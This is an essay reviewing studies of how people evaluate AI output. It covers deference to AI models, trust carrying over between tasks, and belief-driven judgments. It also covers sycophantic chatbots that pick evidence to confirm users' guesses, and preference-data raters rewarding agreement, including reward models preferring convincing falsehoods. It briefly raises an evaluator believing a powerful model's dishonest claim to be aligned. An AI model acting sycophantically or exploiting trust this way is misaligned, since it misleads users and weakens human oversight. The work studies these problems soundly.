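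The group that read both arguments moved less toward GPT-3.5's answer and was more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, and the group's confidence was a slightly worse guide to whether they were right. Still, the finding is one reason to be interested in debate, which also shows the judge both sides.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

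An earlier study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), was more encouraging. Participants answered difficult questions by talking to an unreliable AI model. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, so they couldn't read the whole story.

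The study was small, with five people per benchmark answering 100 questions. For each benchmark, the researchers excluded one of the five for scoring too well alone, because they needed participants who knew less than the model. On MMLU, the excluded person got 84% right without help, compared with 57% for the other four.

Recchia and colleagues found that shorter conversations were more likely to end in a correct answer on MMLU, and suggested that people had answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy could produce the whole gain. MMLU questions have four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the others will score about 57%. Suppose that instead of guessing she accepts the model's answers, and that the model is right two thirds of the time, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. She will then score 81%, 14 points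 more than the model, without evaluating any of its arguments.

With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy makes her right 97% of the time, a gain of only two points. She still accepts every mistake the model makes on questions she can't answer herself. These are the mistakes that matter when a model knows more than its supervisors.

The evidence that Bowman and colleagues' participants did this is indirect. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a repeat of the study with a stronger model, where conversations averaged 3.6 human turns before right answers and 5.8 before wrong ones. But people may talk longer about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference, and participants couldn't have known the answers in advance. They still beat the model there, so they must have contributed something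 other than prior knowledge.

### Do people who trust AI miss more of its mistakes?

Recchia and colleagues told all their participants the same thing about the AI, but evaluators also bring their own opinions of AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, with errors like those that real language models make. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

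About 1,230 participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those with a favorable view missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did, even though the task had objectively right answers.

Skeptics also rejected more of the correct figures, so at least part of their advantage came from being less willing to accept any figure, rather than from being better at spotting errors. This helped because most of the scored figures were wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same skepticism could lower accuracy. The researchers also didn't assign attitudes at random, so skeptics may have differed from other participants in ways the survey didn't measure.

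Participants caught more errors when they only had to compare the AI's figure with the table. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. On one table the AI's figure was right, but seeing this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. People who lack the relevant knowledge can therefore wrongly reject an answer as well as wrongly accept one, whatever they think of AI.

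Beck and colleagues also tried to change participants' beliefs about the AI by making its first three figures all correct or all wrong. This had no meaningful effect on how participants judged the rest. The researchers suggest that participants may have already held firm opinions, or may have judged each figure on its own. Another possible reason is that participants had to work out for themselves whether the first three figures were correct. In Jones and colleagues' study of AI advisers, a good record made a difference only when people learned the correct answers.

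A bonus for the most accurate participants didn't help. People flagged fewer errors, including fewer real ones, when they had to type in the correct figure each time, so they may sometimes accept the AI's answer to save effort rather than because they trust it.

### Trust that carries over from other tasks

Clear feedback changes what people believe about an AI, and they apply what they learn to unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on three tasks in random order: grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to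 be right next time.

Participants who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as the rules of probability required, given their starting beliefs. The more accurate they thought the AI was, the more often they let it answer.

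Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover of trust between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. The same AI did all three tasks, so people could reasonably use its performance on one to judge how it would do on the others. But its actual accuracy differed widely between tasks, and someone who moved from the picture questions to grammar would have started with too much trust and been slow to lose it. Since participants chose whether to rely on the AI before seeing its answer, the experiment shows how trust carries over between tasks but doesn't test whether that trust makes people miss flaws in an argument.

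People who use one chatbot for many purposes get the clearest feedback on tasks where mistakes are easy to see, such as coding, where an error can stop the program from running. If they carry the resulting trust over to law or medicine, they will approach the chatbot's answers there much as Recchia and colleagues' participants did. Recchia and colleagues raise a more serious case, in which an evaluator must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human goals. The evaluator may be inclined to believe the model because it has been right about so much else, even though its competence on other questions is little evidence that this claim is honest.

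## Is it a mistake to trust reasoning more because its conclusion seems true?

It is not always a mistake to trust reasoning more because its conclusion seems true. An evaluator with good grounds for a belief has some reason to trust an argument that supports it, and a stronger reason to distrust one that contradicts it. She makes a mistake if she checks the supporting argument less carefully but reports as much confidence as a careful check would have given her. Even if she makes no mistake, her verdict can be a poor training label, because it may depend more on what she already believed than on what the AI wrote.

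### Why an implausible conclusion counts against an argument

Mathematics teachers sometimes show students a "proof" that 1 = 2. Students who can't find the faulty step, usually a hidden division by zero, are still right to reject the proof. They have far more reason to believe that 1 is not 2 than to trust their ability to spot errors in algebra.

A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so its conclusion must be true. This means an argument can't be more likely to be sound than its conclusion is to be true. Someone who gives a conclusion a 5% chance of being true should give any argument for it at most a 5% chance of being sound, even before reading it. Many AI rationales are looser than proofs, and careful reasoning from incomplete evidence can reach a false conclusion without any mistake, but a false conclusion still makes it more likely that the reasoning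 contains a mistake.

An evaluator's agreement with a conclusion is weaker evidence for the argument than her disagreement would be against it, because people and AIs often give bad arguments for true conclusions. Suppose 70% of an AI's arguments for true conclusions are sound, and none of its arguments for false ones are. If the evaluator thinks a conclusion is 10% likely to be true, she should think the argument for it is 7% likely to be sound. If she thinks the conclusion is 90% likely, that rises to 63%, so she should still expect a flaw more than a third of the time.

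In a 1993 paper, *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Jonathan Koehler tested whether scientists' prior beliefs affect how they judge research. In one study, graduate students in the sciences judged research reports. In another, parapsychologists and skeptics judged a hypothetical experiment on extrasensory perception. Both studies found that people judged research more favorably when it agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger for general judgments, such as overall methodological quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate.

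Koehler concluded that trusting research more when its conclusion seems true may be defensible on a Bayesian analysis, which revises beliefs by the rules of probability. For example, someone who thinks telepathy is almost impossible should suspect that an experiment that finds it has an unreported flaw. Koehler also gave arguments against judging science this way.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that it can be correct to use a belief to discount evidence and then treat the remaining evidence as support for that belief, even though this sounds circular. Lord and colleagues, who ran the 1979 capital punishment experiment, accepted that people may reasonably rate unwelcome studies lower, but they considered the second step a mistake.

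In one of their examples, a patient has one of four diseases, A1, A2, B1 or B2. The two type A diseases need one treatment, and the two type B diseases need another. A doctor gives A1 a 5% chance, A2 30%, B1 40% and B2 25%, so she is 65% sure that the disease is type B. She then gets two test results, one pointing to A1 and the other to B1. Each test identifies the true disease 70% of the time and otherwise names one of the other three at random.

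At least one test must be wrong, and it is probably the one that points to A1, which the doctor considered least likely. By the rules of probability, her confidence in type B should rise to 82%. A colleague who started with the opposite beliefs should become 82% sure of type A after seeing the same two results.

Jern and colleagues gave 417 people similar problems. For some, the two conflicting results should have increased their certainty, and for others the results should have made no difference. When the researchers pointed out that the two tests couldn't both be right, 43% of the first group and 22% of the second became more certain. Without that reminder, the most common response in the first group (40%) was to become less certain. Prior beliefs shifted people's responses in the direction that is correct under probability theory, but many people still answered incorrectly.

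In *Key Insight*, a post on political reasoning, Kahan defends a rule that seems to forbid this kind of reasoning. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Kahan argues that people who want accurate beliefs should set this weight independently of what they already think. Someone who sets it entirely by her prior belief will never change her mind, and someone who sets it partly that way will learn more slowly. But the two doctors follow Kahan's rule, because they agree about how accurate the tests are. They reach opposite conclusions only because they started with different beliefs about the diseases.

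### When does agreement lead to overconfidence?

Suppose an AI's argument has an 80% chance of surviving an evaluator's check if its conclusion is true, and a 40% chance if its conclusion is false. If she starts with a probability p that the conclusion is true and finds no fault, her new probability should be

p × 0.8 / (p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × 0.4).

An evaluator who is 90% confident in a conclusion before reading an argument for it ends at about 95%, and one who starts at 10% ends at about 18%. Both gave the argument the same weight and became more confident in its conclusion. The first can reasonably accept the conclusion and the second can reasonably reject it, although neither found a fault in the argument.

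Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) recommends treating confirmation bias as a normal form of reasoning and asking when it fails. In this example, it can fail if the first evaluator checks the argument less carefully because she agrees with its conclusion. If that raises the chance that an argument for a false conclusion survives her check from 40% to 70%, the formula gives about 91% instead of 95%. Checking less may be reasonable, since checking takes time and she was already fairly sure, but she is wrong to still report 95%, because that figure assumes a full check.

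She then puts her chance of being wrong at 5% when it is really 9%. The problem gets worse if she reads several arguments. After five independent arguments have passed her lighter check, she will report 99.7% confidence, but the evidence justifies only 94.6%. Recchia and colleagues' participants may have made a similar mistake if they overrated their own research.

It is a sign of trouble if an evaluator can predict which way her confidence will move on average. With the full check, someone who starts at 90% will find no fault 76% of the time and rise to 95%. The other 24% of the time, she will think she has found one and fall to 75%. The average is still 90%, so reading the argument doesn't raise her expected confidence. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian reasoning rules out predictable shifts whatever someone's background beliefs. Before they saw the test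 results, even the two doctors could not have expected to become surer on average.

Dorst thinks predictable shifts in belief can be rational, but only when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. A long AI argument on an unfamiliar subject may well be ambiguous in this sense.

Hahn and Harris (2014) argue that researchers are too quick to call judgments biased. They want evidence that the judgments are wrong on average across a range of cases, and that this reduces accuracy. An experiment on AI advice can't meet this standard if it never establishes which answers were right, however strongly participants favor advice that agrees with them.

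### Why a sound judgment can be a bad label

Suppose a company hires the two evaluators from the example to rate AI arguments, and both check each argument fully and reason perfectly. The table shows how likely each evaluator should think it is that a conclusion is true after checking the argument for it.

| Starting belief | No fault found | Fault found |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 75% |
| 10% | 18% | 4% |

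Suppose two raters check the same argument, and only the first thinks its conclusion is probably true. If they judge the argument only by whether they believe its conclusion, the first will approve it and the second will reject it, whether or not they find a fault. Their labels therefore contain no information about the quality of the reasoning. A company that wants its model to reason better needs to know whether the raters found a fault in the argument.

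Asking raters for probabilities preserves some of that information, but it risks counting their beliefs more than once. Suppose three raters are 90% sure of a conclusion because they all read it in the same textbook. Each checks the argument independently, finds no fault and reports about 95%, or odds of 18 to 1. The textbook gives odds of 9 to 1 and each check doubles them, so the combined odds should be 9 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 72 to 1.

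If the company treats the three reports as independent evidence, it will count the textbook three times and get odds of 18 × 18 × 18, or 5,832 to 1. If the textbook is unreliable, the company shouldn't count it at all. Starting from even odds, the three checks alone support only 8 to 1.

The company could correct for this if raters also gave their probabilities before reading the argument. Dividing a rater's final odds (18) by her starting odds (9) recovers the factor of 2 that came from her check. The company can't do this calculation if it only records which response she preferred.

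Scientific journals have a similar problem. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to judge manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers often disagreed with one another and were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical views. An editor asking whether the methods were sound would have received verdicts that partly reflected those views.

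People usually give some weight to the quality of evidence even when they have prior beliefs about its conclusion. Allard, Clavien and Molina Pérez (2023), in *Nudging accurate scientific communication*, asked people to imagine being science journalists deciding how much to emphasize two studies with opposite results. In the larger of two experiments, more than 1,100 British participants favored studies with a randomized control group or a larger sample, but they also favored results that matched their intuitions.

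Participants who were certain that a treatment worked favored the study that found an effect more strongly than participants with no opinion did. The difference was about 0.58 points on a five-point scale, roughly the combined effect of a control group and a larger sample.

Raters still have reason to use what they know, because it often helps them catch errors. Suppose half of an AI's conclusions are true, and a rater's prior beliefs are right 90% of the time. If she approves the conclusions she believes and rejects the rest, 90% of her labels will be right about the conclusion. If she ignores her beliefs and approves every argument that survives her check, she will approve 80% of the arguments for true conclusions and reject 60% of those for false ones, so only 70% of her labels will be right.

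With these numbers, labels based on belief are more accurate whenever the rater's beliefs are right more than 70% of the time. A specialist grading answers in her own field may well be right that often. This is less likely on questions where the model knows more than the rater, or where most raters share a misconception. Hiring more raters does little to correct a shared misconception, but it may help when raters check the argument itself, since different raters may notice different flaws.

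A rater can use her knowledge to judge an argument without basing her label on whether she believes the conclusion. For example, she might reject the argument that summer comes from being closer to the Sun by pointing out that Australia has winter in July, which other people can check. If she rejects it only because the conclusion seems wrong to her, her label reflects only that belief. But a company that accepted only specific objections would lose some useful information, because an experienced doctor may sense that a diagnosis is wrong before she can explain why.

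### When the AI chooses evidence to suit the listener

The chance that a false argument is accepted depends on how carefully the evaluator checks it, but it can also depend on the AI, which may choose its evidence to fit what the user has told it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model what happens to a rational user who doesn't realize the AI is doing this.

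The user starts with some evidence and several hypotheses that might explain it. She picks one, with a probability equal to how likely she thinks it is, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would reply with a new example drawn from the real world, and after enough examples she would converge on the truth. A sycophantic chatbot replies with the kind of example that her hypothesis predicts. If she treats these examples as impartial evidence, she will become more confident in her hypothesis as they accumulate, even though they depend only on what she said.

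Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across all such users doesn't change:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is the user's initial evidence, and d₁ is the chatbot's example. The average covers all the hypotheses users might name and all the examples they might receive.

For instance, suppose 100 users are each 70% sure of hypothesis A and 30% sure of hypothesis B. One kind of example turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 40% of the time if B is true. Seventy users name A, so the chatbot picks examples as if A were true, and their confidence in A rises to 75% on average. The other 30 name B, so it picks examples as if B were true, and their confidence in A falls to 59% on average. The average across all 100 is still 70%. Both groups have become surer of the hypothesis they named, and this would have happened whichever hypothesis was true.

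All of this can happen without confirmation bias. The user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot would have given her the same evidence whatever she had said.

Batista and Griffiths tested the model with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

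| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly, from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no instructions on how to choose sequences had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to flatter participants but not how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule.

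A participant who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 next. That sequence fits the true rule, so checking it for errors wouldn't have helped her. She needed a sequence like 2-8-14, which fits the true rule but not her guess. Hahn and Harris note that looking for examples that fit a hypothesis is often a good strategy. It fails here because the guess is narrower than the true rule, so every sequence of even numbers that fits the guess also fits the rule.

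The difference between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot's choices is large and statistically significant (p < .001). The researchers had also predicted that confirming a guess would be worse than contradicting it, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not significant (p = .14). Dropout was uneven, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment shows that its ordinary behavior was worse than random examples, but not that people would have done better without it.

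### Does agreeable advice make decisions worse?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared chatbot advice with no advice and found less cause for worry. They recruited 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as estimating a tax bill, sharing money with a stranger and choosing how much to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a chat of about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. For some chats, the researchers also instructed the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

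Even without those instructions, the chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and the instructions increased this to 77%. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models, and all raised more supporting than opposing considerations.

Among people who decided alone, those who leaned in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version narrowed it by 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. On tasks with correct answers, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot than when they decided alone.

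Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, and 82.3% expected it to push people further apart. Instead, it narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, although many of the individual effects were not significant. Only one task, in which people stated what they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even marginal evidence of a wider gap. Part of the overall effect may come from three yes-or-no tasks, where choices have little room to become more extreme. With a measure designed to reduce this problem, the gap still narrowed by 0.13 standard deviations.

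Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot raised points people had neglected. More than a third of its points opposed the person's leaning, and people have probably thought less about arguments against their own view. Users may also expect a chatbot to be agreeable and so give its agreement less weight. Extra thinking time is a less likely explanation, because the gap narrowed less when a larger share of the chatbot's points supported the person's leaning.

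The two studies are compatible, because a chatbot can be better than no advice and still much worse than an impartial source. The chatbot also had different opportunities to help in each study. In the number task, participants needed examples that contradicted their guess, and a chatbot that followed the guess left these out. In the decision tasks, the chatbot could explain a tax schedule or mention a risk while still being mostly supportive.

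Conlon and Schwardmann measured whether people moved away from their initial leaning, not whether they noticed flaws in an argument. Their tasks also involved few deeply held beliefs, and they acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm when someone's identity is at stake, as in politics.

Their more sycophantic chatbot did have an effect like the one Batista and Griffiths describe. It increased participants' certainty more than the ordinary chatbot did and reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant.

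## Do raters' beliefs push preference data toward confirming falsehoods?

The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested mostly supported the user's leaning without being told to. One possible reason is that AI companies train chatbots on the choices of people who like agreement. In two of three large preference datasets, raters favor responses that agree with the user, sometimes even when the user is wrong. In the third, they hardly do. It is less clear whether raters' own beliefs cause this preference, because researchers could see what the user wrote but not what the rater thought.

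### What predicts a rater's choice?

Sharma and colleagues published the first direct evidence in 2023. They analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Crowd workers had picked the more helpful response in each pair, and the researchers tried to work out which qualities led them to pick it.

GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or better written. It also judged which agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs that the user had stated or implied. On each feature, a pair scored +1 if response A had more of the quality, −1 if response B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

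P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is the pair's score on one feature, each α is the weight raters gave that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. If the responses are equal on every feature, the total is zero and the probability is 50%. A difference on a single feature moved the probability away from 50% by at most about 6 percentage points.

Agreement with the user was among the best predictors of which response raters chose. This held when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time or removed other features from the model, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions. Raters also favored truthful responses, but when two responses seemed equally truthful, they were somewhat more likely to pick the one that agreed with the user.

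A shift of a few points is small, but no single feature had a much larger effect. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs the researchers held back, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same dataset (72%).

One weakness of the regression is that it combines beliefs with preferences. If a user says she is vegetarian and asks for dinner ideas, suggesting lentils agrees with her better than suggesting chicken, and a rater should prefer it. Some of the effect must come from cases like this. The regression also uses GPT-4 to judge truthfulness, so it treats any falsehood GPT-4 missed as true.

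### Corrections against convincing falsehoods

The misconception test mentioned earlier shows what raters do when the user is plainly wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions for it, such as the belief that the Earth is closest to the Sun during the summer. About half came from an existing benchmark and a podcast about health myths. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked its suggestions.

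A language model wrote both the corrections, which explained why the user was wrong, and the responses that argued for the misconception. To make the false responses as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so these responses are closer to a worst case than to ordinary chatbot output.

Five crowd workers, instructed not to look anything up, judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers had sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels, based on how probable Claude 2, an Anthropic model, rated each one. "Climate change is a hoax" was at the easiest level, the belief about summer at the fourth, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" at the hardest.

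The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 was itself trained partly on HH-RLHF, and it made similar mistakes. It scored the false response above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. This proves little, since a bare correction gives the user no information. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but at the hardest level it still scored the false response higher 45% of the time.

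If raters favor answers that match their own beliefs, that could explain why they did worse on harder misconceptions, which more people probably believe. But a rater with no opinion about the Sun's color who couldn't look anything up would also struggle to choose between two confident paragraphs, and might pick the more persuasive one. The researchers didn't ask raters beforehand what they believed, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

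Sharma and colleagues warn that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. Any true ones are likely to be at the harder difficulty levels, because Claude 2 would have rated them as more probable. A rater who preferred the response that agreed with one of them would have been right.

### Who wrote the prompts?

In the misconception test, the user and the rater were different people. Papers disagree about whether this was also true of HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, write that HH-RLHF's crowd workers chose responses "as if they had written the requests", which suggests that someone else wrote the requests.

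The workers who compared the responses had also written the requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the dataset, explains that a worker typed a message, saw two responses, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Because of this author-coupled labelling, the regression result that raters preferred agreement with "the user" means that they preferred agreement with themselves.

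Her message may not have expressed her real opinion. A worker could ask for advice about a dog she didn't own, and the dataset doesn't record which details were invented. The company's suggestions for the helpfulness task were mostly about rewriting and summarizing text. It also encouraged workers to test the model with nonsense such as "Why is it important to include machine screws when cooking pasta?", but that was for a separate task about harmful responses, and the regression used only the helpfulness data.

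The instructions also told workers to check specific facts and to "be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false". A worker who believes that summer comes from being closer to the Sun could follow this rule conscientiously and still reject the right answer, because she thinks it is false. Bai and colleagues didn't expect much fact-checking, and they noticed that workers often preferred responses containing broken web links.

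Early in the project, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of these labels, so a misconception shared by only a handful of them could have affected many comparisons. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. This shows that the labels depend heavily on who provides them, although it doesn't show who was right.

Bai and colleagues also had workers review one another's conversations and rate the same pairs of responses, so the reviewed pairs had ratings from both the worker who wrote the prompt and one who did not. If prompt writers favored responses that agreed with the prompt more than reviewers did, a likely reason would be that the writers preferred agreement with their own views. The researchers instead used the reviews to look for a measure of data quality. They found that agreement between writers and reviewers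 was a poor guide to quality, partly because writers who discussed difficult topics often had lower agreement with reviewers.

### When is agreement a mistake?

Agreeing with a user is a mistake only when the user should have been corrected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, therefore built an AI grader that considers whether the user was right. It first labels each of the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other categories. It then rates the response's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). If the response doesn't challenge a claim that needs correcting, the grader flags it as inappropriate agreement.

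Three of the researchers checked the grader on 299 examples, and it matched their majority verdict on 275. In the other 24, it flagged a response that most of them considered acceptable, so it probably overcounts inappropriate agreement somewhat.

The researchers applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. For Chatbot Arena, members of the public type a prompt into a website and choose between two responses, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, people in five countries choose among four responses. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

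| Dataset | Preferred the more agreeable response | Both equally agreeable | Preferred the less agreeable response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

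The gaps also depended on the kind of claim the user had made:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

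In HH-RLHF, raters favored agreement most strongly where it was often appropriate. A rater who prefers the response that confirms a true statement is judging correctly, so some of the effect that Sharma and colleagues found is probably harmless. This narrows their claim. The data show that raters in some settings reward agreement with some kinds of mistaken claim, but they don't show that people reward flattery whatever the user says.

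The clearest example comes from Chatbot Arena, where raters preferred the more agreeable response much more often than the less agreeable one when the user made an invalid moral claim. In one of the researchers' examples of a moral claim that needs a challenge, a tenant whose landlord ignored mold wants to use several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. A good response would sympathize about the mold but object to the fake reviews.

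Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, a gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. The +23.4 gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but the +3.4 and −2.3 gaps could both reflect no real preference. The gaps also don't account for other differences between responses, which the earlier regression tried to adjust for. A more agreeable response may have won because it was clearer or more complete.

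### Do raters reject the wrong kind of agreement?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the grader flagged preferred responses for inappropriate agreement more often than rejected ones, but by only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They take these small differences as further evidence that the problem is limited.

These differences are small partly because raters seldom had a relevant choice. In at least 80% of pairs, the grader flagged both responses or neither. We can also use the published figures to look only at pairs in which exactly one response made a mistake, and to compare inappropriate agreement with the opposite mistake, pushing back on a claim that didn't warrant it.

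| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which one response agreed inappropriately | 15.2% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| How often raters preferred that response | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Pairs in which one response pushed back inappropriately | 14.4% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| How often raters preferred that response | 41% | 26% | 39% |

If raters could spot inappropriate agreement and wanted to avoid it, they would have chosen it much less than half the time. They didn't do this in any of the three datasets. They were better at rejecting inappropriate pushback, especially in Chatbot Arena.

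Raters who dislike disagreement would show this pattern of rejecting mistaken pushback and accepting mistaken agreement, but so would raters who honestly rely on their own beliefs. A rater who wrote the prompt probably believes the claims in it. If those claims are true, she can easily see that a response is wrong to challenge them, but if they are false, a response that agrees with them looks correct to her.

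The grader's mistakes make the size of these effects uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis with two other AI models, those models matched the original grader's judgment of which response was more agreeable, or whether the two were equal, in only 54% and 61% of pairs. The gap was still positive in every dataset with all three graders. Random grading errors tend to hide a real preference, so raters may favor agreement more than measured. Systematic errors, such as overcounting inappropriate agreement, could distort the results in either direction.

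The grader also recorded how open the user seemed to disagreement. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the user was also the rater, so this roughly indicates how firmly the rater held her view. For contested claims, the gap in Chatbot Arena was +18.8 when the user seemed closed to disagreement and +6.0 when she gave mixed signals. In HH-RLHF, the gaps were +19.5 and +11.7. Raters with firmer opinions may therefore reward agreement more. But users who seemed closed to disagreement were often upset or defensive, and a gentler response may have suited them better. In Community Alignment, the pattern for contested claims was reversed, with a gap of +6.2 when the user seemed closed to disagreement and +11.6 when she gave mixed signals.

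### How could companies collect better data?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because raters play a different role in each. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may choose the response she likes, while someone working on Community Alignment may think more explicitly about values. The researchers recommend that companies recruit more representative raters and sample more diverse responses.

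Community Alignment's small overall gap may reflect opposite preferences that cancel out, so it doesn't show that its raters always resisted false claims. Among American participants, the gap was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. Both figures are imprecise because they come from fewer than 400 comparisons.

The researchers also recommend checking how many examples of each kind a dataset contains and adjusting their weight before training. Suppose the user is right in 900 pairs and wrong in 100. Raters prefer the response that agrees with her in 60% of the pairs where she is right and 40% of those where she is wrong. Agreement then wins 580 of the 1,000 comparisons, and a reward model could learn that agreement is usually good. If both groups have equal total weight, agreement wins half the time. Favoring agreement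 in general then doesn't help the reward model predict raters' choices, so it has to learn when the user is right.

Rebalancing the data works only if raters prefer corrections when the user is wrong. In Chatbot Arena, they did not prefer corrections of invalid moral claims, so giving those comparisons more weight would reinforce the wrong behavior. The company would need new labels from people who don't share the user's view. It would also have to decide which claims are valid, and any mistakes would end up in the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on rebalanced data, so the benefit remains untested.

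### How stable are raters' judgments?

Raters' beliefs can bias preference data only if raters have beliefs that affect their choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a genuine preference. People often answer survey questions they have no opinion on, or make up a preference on the spot, and the researchers think raters do the same.

They looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets: PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 19.9% of cases in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help disabling a nuclear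 reactor's safety systems, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person had given clearly different scores to identical responses. They inferred the reasons from the content of the conversations, without asking the raters, and attributed 25 cases to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. They also propose checking whether ratings are consistent over time and across wordings, orders and related questions, and giving less weight to those that aren't.

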